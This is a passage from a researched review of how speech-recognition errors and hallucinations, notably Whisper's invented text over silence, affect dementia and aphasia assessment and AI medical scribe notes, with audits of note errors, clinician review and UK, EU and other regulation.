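Programs that detect dementia from speech often measure things such as how many different words people use and how complex their sentences are. Early results suggested that these programs needed manual transcripts. *A Review of Automated Speech and Language Features* (2019) describes a study in which a classifier told two groups of speakers apart with over 90% accuracy from manual transcripts and 79% from automatic ones.

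Some recognition errors affect the detection of Alzheimer's disease more than others. For *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova (2019) added controlled amounts of artificial error to transcripts. Deleted words hurt detection the most, because they distort measures of sentence structure. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024) explains why a classifier can work despite a high error rate. Many of the errors were in common words such as "the" and "of", which reveal little about the disease, and only 9% were in the more revealing words central to the task.

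Recognition errors can even help a classifier. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Manual Transcripts*, ran 18 recognisers, each with and without fine-tuning, on recordings of people describing a picture of a kitchen scene. Half of the speakers had Alzheimer's disease. The researchers then tested how well the same kind of classifier could identify those with the disease from each of the 36 sets of automatic transcripts and from manual ones.

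| Transcripts | WER | Speakers classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | – | 81.7% |
| Whisper large-v2, fine-tuned | 28.7% | 84.6% |
| Whisper small, not fine-tuned | 49.9% | 82.1% |
| Whisper large-v3, fine-tuned | 26.4% | 79.2% |

The most accurate recogniser, in the last row, gave worse results than one that got half the words wrong. Liu and colleagues found that recognition errors shortened the patients' transcripts and raised the share of fillers and repetitions. The software made more errors on patients' speech than on healthy speakers', and the classifier could use the resulting changes in the transcripts to tell the two groups apart.

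The improvement is small and may be partly due to chance. The test set had 48 people, so each person accounts for about two percentage points, and the best automatic transcripts beat the manual ones by less than three. Only 7 of the 36 sets did better than the manual transcripts with this classifier. But the explanation is plausible, because recognisers do make more errors on patients' speech. In *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026), a collection of German recordings, all three recognisers had higher error rates for people with mild cognitive impairment than for healthy speakers, and higher still for people with dementia.

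This also helps reconcile the results on deleted words. Artificial deletions remove information, presumably from patients and healthy speakers alike. Real deletions are more common in patients' speech, so the number of missing words is itself some indication of whether the speaker is a patient.

A classifier trained on dozens of labelled transcripts from the same recogniser can use its pattern of errors on patients' speech as a clue, but a clinician reading a single transcript can't. The clinician can't tell whether a sentence is short because the patient stopped or because the software dropped the end. If the clinician takes the text at face value, the patient's language looks poorer than it is. The clue can also fail for the classifier, because a healthy person with a strong accent or a bad microphone could get a short, broken transcript too, and a software update could change the error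 pattern the classifier was trained on.

The findings on common words don't apply to aphasia either. A person with non-fluent aphasia who says "walk dog" has left out the kind of word that barely matters in detecting Alzheimer's disease. If a recogniser writes "walk the dog", the added word makes little difference to a dementia classifier but hides a main sign of aphasia. Patel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which language models identified whether people had aphasia and which type. Such a model can only use the errors that remain in the transcript, so a result from careful manual transcripts would not carry over to transcripts from a recogniser that corrects grammar.

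### Whether anyone has been misdiagnosed

The researchers in these studies infer harm from scores, and none reports a patient who was misdiagnosed because of an automatic transcript. Patel and colleagues warn that unreliable models could lead to misdiagnosis or delayed treatment, but they used existing recordings of children and did not track clinical decisions.

The changed severity scores of the eight Korean children are the closest thing to direct evidence that recognition errors mislead assessment. But the pathologists had already made their own assessment, and the study includes no finding that any child's treatment would have been different. To measure any harm, researchers could give pathologists the same speech samples with either a manual or an automatic transcript and count how often the diagnosis differed.

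The risk also depends on whether a clinician hears the speech. A speech-language pathologist who heard a child say "goed" may remember it, or at least sense that the transcript looks too good. A screening program that ranks a waiting list from transcripts has no such check. If speech recognition corrected a child's errors, the program could put that child at the bottom of the list, and the family might never find out why.

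## Transcribed text that nobody said

A recogniser can also hallucinate, writing words when nobody is speaking. In one recording described in *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a person retelling a fairy tale said "Cinderella danced with the prince and…", and OpenAI's Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" Because a misheard word resembles the sound, a reader who sees "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins", but an invented sentence contains no such clue.

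Some cases are hard to classify. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical recording in which the speaker said "probably i i had asthma" and Meta's SeamlessM4T wrote "What about Erasmus?" Human judges labelled this a hallucination, although "Erasmus" sounds a little like "asthma".

The problem comes from how a text decoder stops. Whisper's decoder can't output a symbol for silence, as Zolkepli (2026) points out in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, so the only correct output for a silent recording is an immediate end marker. If the decoder outputs "thank" instead, there is no speech in the recording to correct the error, and "you" and the rest of a stock sentence tend to follow.

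*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of 301,317 recordings without speech. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of these outputs. Other outputs credited subtitle writers, which suggests that the model learned these phrases from video captions.

A CTC model can output blanks during silence, so it should be less prone to transcribing words nobody said. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disrupted a CTC model and a transducer by skipping the last block of each encoder. The output was garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 transcripts they judged was a fluent invention. But the fault was artificial, so the result doesn't show that these designs never invent text in ordinary use.

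### Careless Whisper

Koenecke and colleagues ran the first large outside study of the problem. They took recordings of 437 people with and without aphasia from AphasiaBank, cut them into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, and sent them to Whisper in April and again in May 2023. Invented text tends to change from run to run, so they looked for segments whose two transcripts differed, then checked these by hand. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April Whisper added a line about softened butter, and in May it added one about egg wash.

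They confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was identical in both runs.

The 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers judged 38% of these harmful. Of the 312, 19% contained violence, sexual content or stereotypes; 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions; and 8% contained false authority, such as a web address or thanks to viewers. A clinician would probably notice and delete "Thank you for watching!" Made-up relationships and health conditions are more worrying in a medical note, but the category that includes them was rare, appearing in about 40 of some 26,000 transcripts, or one in 650.

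Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. The researchers suspected that pauses contributed, since an average of 41% of each aphasia segment contained no voice, compared with 15% for the other speakers. Within each group, though, the link was weak. Among speakers with aphasia, the share of a segment without voice averaged 42.4% when Whisper invented text and 40.6% when it didn't.

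When the researchers reran the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations, probably because OpenAI had updated Whisper in November. They found no hallucinations when systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI transcribed the same segments, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. This comparison favoured the other systems, because the researchers had picked segments on which Whisper failed, and any hallucinations by the other systems would probably be in different segments.

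### A hospital tool built on Whisper

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used a Whisper-based tool from Nabla, whose scribe later did well in the UCLA trial (Burke and Schellmann, 2024, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*). Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in high-risk settings. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*.

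Some of the rates in the article sound far higher than 1.4%. A University of Michigan researcher, for example, found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings. But long recordings offer more chances for an error. If each ten-second segment had a 1.4% chance of an invention, independently of the others, a recording of 115 segments (about 19 minutes) would have an 80% chance of at least one:

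1 − (1 − 0.014)^115 = 0.80

The investigation did not report any patient being harmed by an invented sentence, and the confidentiality of medical visits makes such cases hard to find. Nabla also erased the original audio, so nobody could compare a transcript with what the patient had said.

Nabla replied in *How Nabla uses Whisper*, by Raison and Humeau, that it had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. Its software splits each draft note into separate facts and checks them against the transcript and the patient's context. Clinicians review the note soon after the visit, and can store the audio if the patient and the clinician's employer agree. The automatic check can catch a fact that the note-writing model made up, but if the recogniser made up a sentence, facts drawn from it would match the transcript.

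Nabla (2024) also ran its model on the 187 segments from *Careless Whisper* and found no hallucinations. This is a weak test because Whisper itself had stopped hallucinating on 175 of them by the previous December. A random sample of new recordings would be a stronger test. OpenAI told PBS's *What to know about an AI transcription tool that hallucinates medical interactions* that it took the issue seriously and was working on improvements.

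### The follow-up audit and the silence experiment

Mei and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote *Careless Whisper*, looked for hallucinations in their October 2023 transcripts from six services. They used automatic scores to flag 1,198 suspicious recordings, then checked these by hand. They confirmed 56 cases in Whisper's transcripts, or 0.9% of the 6,185 recordings. This is a minimum, because the scores might have missed short, plausible hallucinations.

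Of the 56 cases, 53 came from speakers with aphasia. Cases occurred in 1.2% of these speakers' recordings, compared with 0.2% for the other speakers. Most would have been easy to notice, since 35 contained text in a foreign language and 16 contained video captions or website text. Only two were plausible continuations of what the speaker had said. The researchers found no cases in the other five services, but they describe only spot checks of those transcripts.

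They also used a regression to see which features of a recording made hallucination more likely. For the voiceless share of the audio, the coefficient was 2.127. In this kind of regression, a coefficient converts to a change in the odds as follows:

odds multiplier = e^(coefficient × change)

Speakers with aphasia had a voiceless share about 12 percentage points higher than the others, which corresponds to 29% higher odds (e^(2.127 × 0.12) = 1.29). The earlier study's regression gives 28%. In the follow-up, aphasia multiplied the odds by about 4.5 with pauses and noise held constant. That estimate is imprecise because it relies on only three cases among speakers without aphasia, but it suggests that pauses explain only a small part of the difference.

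In February 2024 the researchers tested possible causes of the hallucinations. They made seven altered versions of each of 241 recordings and sent all 1,928 files, including the originals, to Whisper, which produced 150 hallucinations.

| Change to the recording | Significantly more hallucinations? |
|---|---|
| Ten seconds of silence at the start | No |
| One second of white noise at the start | No |
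| One second of white noise mid-sentence | No |
| White noise throughout | Yes |
| Loud real-life noise throughout | Yes |
| Quieter real-life noise throughout | No |
| Recording cut off before the speaker finished | Yes |

Adding silence alone had no clear effect. Cutting the recording short usually made Whisper add a word or two that might have come next. People with aphasia often leave sentences unfinished, which may partly explain why their transcripts contained more hallucinations.

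Barański and colleagues added silence or other sounds before, after or on both sides of 80 recordings that Whisper otherwise transcribed correctly. Whisper produced loops or stock phrases in 17.1% of files with added silence and 21.1% of files with other sounds. For other sounds, the rate was 0.3% when each addition lasted one second and 44.5% when it lasted 30. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, and the rate rose noticeably once a file was longer than that. A short pause is probably harmless, but Whisper may invent text when a patient stays silent for half a minute.

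### Why WER barely registers invented text

In one recording from *Careless Whisper*, a speaker described becoming ill and Whisper added 18 words, including a claim to have taken "hyperactivated antibiotics". If the same sentence appeared in an otherwise perfect transcript of a 1,500-word consultation, the WER would be:

WER = (0 + 0 + 18) / 1,500 = 1.2%

WER is undefined for a recording without speech, because the reference has no words and the formula would divide by zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that any text is a hallucination in this case, so testers can count the recordings that produce some. The count depends on whether punctuation qualifies as text. Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips and at least a punctuation mark for all of them.

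### Newer recognisers

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that other companies' recognisers hallucinate too. The best evidence comes from *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), which ran seven recognisers on 57,390 segments of company earnings calls. Human annotators compared each transcript with the audio for 3,611 segments, selected because they were difficult and the recognisers disagreed on them. The annotators marked only text that matched no sound in the recording.

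All seven systems invented text. Whisper large-v3 did so in 23.8% of the difficult segments, and NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet each did so in about 34%. The rates in ordinary use would be much lower. Across all the calls, the rate would be at least 1.5% for Whisper large-v3 and 2.1% for each of the NVIDIA models. These minimums assume that the systems invented nothing in the segments that nobody checked.

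Most of these inventions were short, such as "you", "okay" or "thank you". But a language model rated more than a quarter of each system's inventions as severe, meaning that they changed or contradicted what the speaker meant, as an invented "yes" could in a medical interview.

The gap between Whisper and its rivals appears larger on audio without speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, tested three recognisers from Chinese companies on recordings of noise. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) tested Whisper.

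| Recogniser | Audio | Recordings with invented text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Sound effects, noise and silence | 40.3% | Barański and colleagues |
| Whisper large-v3 | Mixed non-speech sounds | 86.9% | Aparin and colleagues |
| Whisper large-v3 | Music | 97.0% | Zolkepli |
| Fun-ASR | Noise | 29.3% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| Qwen3-ASR | Noise | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
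| Seed-ASR | Noise | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |

The recordings differed, so the table doesn't give a fair ranking. Whisper's own rate varies from 40% to 97% depending on the test.

Audio-language models also vary in how often they invent speech. *MECAT* (2025) tested several on two clips without speech. One version of Qwen2.5-Omni reported someone saying "I'm gonna be a daddy", while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in either clip. Two clips are far too few to show that Gemini reliably avoids this error. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports that Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B rarely hallucinated on parliamentary speeches, but did so in up to 20% of cases on noisier telephone calls.

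Hallucination is therefore a general problem. Whisper is the best-documented case, including for long, strange passages like those in *Careless Whisper*, and it seems unusually prone to writing text over silence. But SeamlessM4T has also produced whole sentences that nobody said. Atwany and colleagues report that when a speaker in a legal recording said "it can't be done", the model wrote a sentence that began "I'm going to start".

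### Filtering silence, changing the decoding and retraining

The simplest remedy is to remove silence and noise before transcription. A voice activity detector is a program that finds the speech in a recording. When Barański and colleagues used one called Silero to cut everything else from their altered recordings, the hallucination rate fell from 21.3% to 0.2% and the WER from 105% to 8%. An older detector, WebRTC, reduced the hallucination rate only to 12.5%.

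These were clear recordings with noise added around them. A detector might mistake faint or slurred speech for noise and delete it. It also can't help when the recogniser invents words during unclear speech. Cutting pauses would remove information that a speech-language pathologist needs, unless the software keeps the original timing.

Changing how Whisper selects words helped much less. A recogniser can keep several candidate transcripts as it works and pick the best at the end, but keeping five instead of one raised the hallucination rate from 19.5% to 28.2%. Turning on a Whisper setting that skips long silences when it detects a possible hallucination lowered the rate from 21.3% to 14.6%. Some products may lack this kind of safeguard. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models, leaves out several of Whisper's built-in checks.

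Software can also delete loops and known stock phrases after transcription. This cut the WER to 17.1% on its own and to 6.5% when combined with Silero. If the speaker stutters, however, the software could also delete real repetitions.

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that retraining Whisper reduced hallucinations on non-speech audio by more than 80%, with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues instead adjusted Whisper's internal signals while it ran, which lowered the hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3% with a small loss of accuracy.

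A retrained model can fail to transcribe real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training. It produced words for only 16.7% of silent clips, but it correctly transcribed just 41.1% of a set of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3. It also produced no text for 58% of clips in which a sound or word was repeated.

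Zolkepli trained Whisper on silence, noise and artificial recordings of the phrases it tends to invent, so that it would write "thank you for watching" only when someone said it. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and transcribed 82.7% of the short phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of real-world recordings without speech, down from 99.9%, and became less accurate across 58 languages. Zolkepli did not report results for disordered speech, so a clinic would need to check that a model trained this way still transcribes patients who speak faintly or repeat themselves.

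## Whether clinician review and regulation catch the errors

In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents, 13 of which dealt directly with AI scribes or AI-written notes. Those 13 rely mainly on clinicians to find errors before they sign the note. Atiku concludes that future guidance still needs to define what counts as a reasonable check and give clinicians protected time to do it.

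Clinician review works as a safeguard only if clinicians look for the errors and are good at finding them. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) reports that published studies have not established either condition.

### How an error reaches a signed note

In a mock consultation described earlier, a doctor asked about throat swelling, the patient said "Not throat" and the recogniser wrote "not so". The transcript therefore doesn't show that the patient ruled out throat swelling, and a note drafted from it by a language model would probably leave that out. The draft would match the transcript and read well, so the doctor could find the error only by remembering the answer or replaying the recording.

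What a reviewer can find depends on what the clinic has kept.

| What the clinic has kept | Errors a reviewer can find | Errors a reviewer will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recording, transcript and note | Misheard words, and anything the note adds or leaves out | Errors in speech that nobody can make out |
| Transcript and note | Anything the note adds to the transcript or leaves out | Misheard words that still make sense |
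| Note only | Contradictions, and whatever the clinician remembers differently | Most omissions and plausible substitutions |

Replaying a 15-minute consultation takes 15 minutes, so few clinicians are likely to do it routinely even when they can. Once they sign the note, the recording may no longer exist. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows a clinic to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has approved the summary, unless the clinic needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Its sample wording for patients commits the clinic to deleting the recording after the check.

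Deleting the recording protects privacy, but it makes later disputes hard to settle. A patient can ask for a copy, and the clinic should then pause any deletion. That doesn't help someone who first reads the note weeks later. They can still ask for a correction, but the clinic may have only the note and two people's memories to go on.

The exception for monitoring partly solves this problem. A clinic could tell patients that it keeps a random sample of recordings for a few weeks, then have someone compare them with the signed notes. NHS England already expects organisations to audit their notes, but an audit without recordings can't detect a misheard word that fits its context.

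Errors in signed notes can also spread. Elsayed warns that clinicians copy text from one visit's note into the next. A mistake repeated in three notes looks better supported than one that appears only once, even if all three copies come from the same misheard word.

### What audits of draft notes have found

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and audited the resulting 565 notes. In 57 of the consultations, real UK clinicians spoke to actors. Another 45 were simulated US visits, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40.

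An AI model flagged 13,678 possible errors in the notes, then discarded those it rated unimportant, which left 5,898. Two models tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. They upheld 618 errors, which appeared in 177 notes (31.3% of all the notes).

The largest group, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medication. A skin cream called Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine, and ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. Both could be mishearings. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin that the patient would need if they were having a heart attack.

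Other errors clearly arose after transcription. Two of the scribes described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. In another case, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied. The transcript contained the correction, but the note-writing software left it out.

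The audit can't show how many errors came from speech recognition. One scribe received a transcript instead of audio, so it could not make recognition errors. Upheld errors appeared in 21% of its notes, compared with 40% and 42% for the two scribes that received audio. Recognition errors may explain part of that gap, but the products differ in other ways, and Fox and colleagues advise against ranking them.

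None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which may have led them to invent more names and dates than they would in a clinic. Without the invented names and dates, the share of notes with an upheld error falls to 24.8%.

The result also depends heavily on how strictly the reviewer judges. The researchers took 1,295 of the possible errors from 115 notes and compared four ways of reviewing them. Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so. Under the lenient one, it had to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

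| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher model | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to break ties | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Here, "harsher" describes the model that rejected more of the possible errors. Changing only the instruction, with the same notes and model, raised the share of notes counted as having an error from about a quarter to nearly all. When a hospital compares two suppliers' published error rates, the difference may therefore reflect different standards of review.

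Two clinicians checked separate samples without knowing which errors the models had upheld. One, who co-wrote the study, agreed that 20 of 21 upheld errors were genuine, and the other agreed on all 12. But they also judged that all 13 rejected errors they saw were genuine, and the models had initially rated these as important. This suggests that 31.3% is too low by a clinician's standard. It may also show that clinicians tend to agree when someone points out a possible error. The researchers work for a company that sells AI evaluation tools, although they did not use its products in the audit and have released their method.

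Smaller audits with human reviewers have found different mixes of errors. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had medical residents read 11 scripts from real visits aloud to two AI scribes, with a researcher playing the patient. The residents found errors in 31 of the 44 draft notes (70%), with an average of 2.9 errors per note. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, compared with 23% in Fox and colleagues' audit.

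The strict instruction explains little of that difference. When the harsher model was given the lenient instruction instead, omissions rose only from 22% to 28% of the errors it upheld, a change that could be due to chance. The choice of model had a clearer effect. Under the strict instruction, omissions made up 34% of the errors the gentler model upheld. But only 31% of the possible errors in that sample were omissions to begin with. A human reader looking for omissions may find more than the AI search did, and the audits also covered different products and consultations.

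The two methods of counting agree better when they use the same unit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), 31 physicians used a scribe with real patients and rated 356 of their own draft notes. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of the notes, close to the 15% that Fox and colleagues found, and hallucinations in 11.5%. They could only report what they noticed, so the true rates may be higher.

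Error rates per sentence look much lower. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors annotate 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. Fox and colleagues give the results as hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences. Suppose a note has 20 sentences, each with an independent 1.47% chance of a hallucination. The chance of at least one is:

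1 − (1 − 0.0147)^20 = 0.26

A supplier could truthfully advertise a hallucination rate below 2% for a product even if a quarter of its notes contained a hallucination. Most of the researchers in the sentence study worked for Tortus AI, a scribe company. They compared notes with transcripts, as the Wisconsin trial did for its accuracy scores, so their method would probably miss speech recognition errors.

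These audits provide little evidence about patients with disordered speech because the speakers were actors and researchers reading scripts clearly. Biro and colleagues acknowledge that real patients and clinicians would vary more in language, tone and volume.

### How many errors clinicians notice

The direct way to test review is to plant known errors in draft notes and count how many clinicians correct. Raka and colleagues propose this as training for medical students, who would talk to a simulated patient and then correct a scribe's note with errors added. They found no study measuring whether trainees catch such errors. Testing trainees is important because they are still learning what a note should contain and seem to save the most time. In a study of five academic health centres that Raka and colleagues cite, residents saved 94 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time, compared with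 13 minutes for the average user.

The best result for human review comes from speech recognition in general. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This result may not apply to ambient scribes, whose language models can turn a garbled phrase into a normal sentence. A reviewer may also find it easier to check a dictated sentence, which they composed themselves, than a summary of what two people said.

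Clinicians may miss many errors in ambient notes. In a preprint from a scribe company, Fox and colleagues report that clinicians working without assistance found errors in 6.2% of the notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians missed the errors in about three-quarters of the affected notes. But some of its findings may have been false alarms. In related work by the same company, ten clinicians judged whether possible errors were genuine and agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a score of 0.24, where 1 is full agreement).

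Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. Biro and colleagues explain that clinicians can recognise a wrong statement when they read it, but have to rely on memory to notice a missing one. A clinician who reviews several patients' notes at the end of a session may have forgotten what is missing. In the "Not throat" example, the recogniser's substitution has become an omission by the time the doctor sees the note.

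The time a proper review takes is also a problem. In simulations described in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, as long as UCLA's Nabla users spent on a whole note before they had a scribe. The simulated notes may have been longer or harder, but the comparison suggests that some of the time saved in clinics comes from lighter checking.

Clinicians in one pilot signed nearly 15% of notes without an edit, according to a commentary in Medical Economics (2026), though some of those notes may have been correct as drafted. In the same pilot, 94.7% of notes had no serious errors, which could encourage clinicians to stop checking. At that rate, a clinician would read about 19 notes for each one with a serious error.

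Clinicians notice some errors. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 UK general practitioners in August 2025, 141 of whom used scribes. Of these, 32% said they saw errors often or always, while 55% considered the scribe's output better than their standard notes. The survey can't measure how many errors the doctors missed. Comparing drafts with signed notes would show what clinicians changed, but *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that few studies have done this with real records. Even then, researchers would need the recordings to identify the errors clinicians missed.

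Software could help with the checking but, like people, it tends to miss omissions. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues found that language models were good at detecting content that a note had added or changed, but close to chance at detecting missing content. Their most sensitive method caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones. If 150 of every 1,000 notes had an omission, the method would correctly flag about 55 notes and wrongly flag about 53. Clinicians would soon learn that about half the warnings were false, and about 95 notes with omissions would get no warning. The researchers also found that the settings did not transfer from their test notes to the scribes' notes, so a clinic would have to adjust them before using the method.

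### Errors that patients found

Some errors get through review and reach the patient. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began looking into AI scribes after people told local Healthwatch branches about mistakes in their records. Its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026) combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts that people chose to submit.

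In one account, a summary gave the wrong diagnosis. The patient noticed because they were a health professional, and the clinic eventually corrected the record but called the mistake a typo. Another patient, who had a communication disability, read the scribe's notes in the NHS app. The notes did not match what the patient remembered or had meant to say. Their speech and language therapist had already written to the practice twice about the adjustments the patient needed.

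When a doctor has misunderstood a patient with disordered speech, the patient is the best person to check the draft note, but may have trouble reading it or explaining what is wrong. Healthwatch's account doesn't show whether the scribe or the doctor caused the error.

The August news article *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further cases. One patient's test result was "null demyelination", meaning that they did not have a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null", and the patient heard that they had the condition. Another scribe recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

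These accounts show that errors get past clinicians, but not how often. People with a complaint were more likely to respond, and Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes produce more inaccuracies than clinicians do. Patients also miss errors, and those who don't know about a scribe have less reason to check the record. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, though many of their clinicians probably didn't use one.

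Among the public, 38% favour the NHS rollout and 37% oppose it. Disabled people are more sceptical than others. 69% of people would be more comfortable if the clinician clearly committed to checking the output. Healthwatch wants regulators to agree on national standards covering how clinicians should check summaries and where patients can complain.

### Device rules in the UK and elsewhere

In Great Britain, most scribes do not have to meet the safety rules for medical devices. The device regulator's guidance of 29 July, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (MHRA, 2026), does not class a product as a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a conversation, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. A product is a device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses, or to order tests without a clinician's approval.

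A maker's claims can decide whether a scribe counts as a medical device. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only writes summaries is a device because its advertising says it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning"; an identical product without that claim is not. The scribe's error rate does not affect the classification. The MHRA expects makers to reduce known risks such as hallucination through design before relying on warnings, but its guidance does not cover how to use non-device products safely.

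The Royal College of Physicians objected that the decision reversed an NHS requirement for suppliers to register as makers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, before joining the national register. It argues that scribes interpret and prioritise what people say as well as transcribing it. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports similar concerns from doctors and patient advocates, who say the decision leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess. The industry body techUK welcomed the decision's clarity.

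The old requirement to register as Class I did not mean that anyone independent had tested a scribe's accuracy, because the British rules make outside certification compulsory only from Class IIa upwards. The more important loss is the legal duty of medical device makers to monitor their products and report serious incidents. The device rules do not impose that duty on a maker whose scribe falls outside them.

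NHS England still requires suppliers of all digital health products to prepare a safety case, whether or not the product is a medical device. But suppliers certify themselves for the national register, and NHS England only checks that their applications are complete. England's health safety investigator has also begun an investigation, according to *AVT* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mills & Reeve.

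The clinician who uses the scribe is accountable for the accuracy of the record, but Elsayed points out that the supplier controls the scribe's design and updates. NHS England describes legal liability as largely uncharted and warns that it may fall on the NHS organisation.

Australia draws a similar line to Britain's. Fox and colleagues report that its regulator exempts scribes that only transcribe but regulates those that produce a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician did not state. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration was still consulting on generative AI in medical devices in August 2026. In July 2026, the Government Accountability Office found few independent studies of how accurate AI note-taking tools are.

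The British ruling does not determine a scribe's status in the European Union, which has its own device regulations. These also apply in Northern Ireland. Biro and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the safety of their products, although their duties depend on how the Act classifies each product.

Canadian guidance comes largely from the provinces and often concerns privacy and consent. Atiku lists checklists from the privacy commissioners of Ontario and Saskatchewan, and consent scripts from Manitoba and Prince Edward Island. Even scribes recommended by Ontario's government made errors in tests examined by the province's auditor general, the blog Crooks and Liars (2026) reported. In two simulated consultations, the scribes regularly produced wrong, incomplete or invented information.

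### Rules on disordered speech and reference transcripts

NHS England's guidance comes closest to addressing disordered speech, but it does not set a test for it. It gives a general warning about speech disorders and suggests that buyers ask whether a product can handle conditions such as aphasia. It also tells them to ask whether the software removes long silences, which matters for patients who pause to find a word. The guidance says buyers should confirm that a product works well for people with different accents, but it does not say the same for people with speech disorders.

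The guidance also tells buyers to ask for the supplier's error and omission rates. It doesn't specify how to measure them or require the supplier to disclose whether it used clean or verbatim reference transcripts. A supplier could give an error rate measured on fluent speakers and scored against clean transcripts, which would tell a speech-language pathologist almost nothing about how the product transcribes stuttered speech.

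Atiku recommends that future guidance require monitoring across accents, languages and speech differences, which suggests that the 74 documents do not yet require this consistently. Elsayed recommends that each organisation test a product on site with speech and voice disorders before using it.

A clinician's signature offers even less protection against errors in speech-language pathology than in general medicine. An automatic transcript in ordinary spelling does not show which sounds a child made, so a speech-language pathologist who approves one still has to listen to the recording to find out. If the clinic deletes the audio after approval, as is usual with ambient scribes, nobody can repeat or check the assessment of those sounds.
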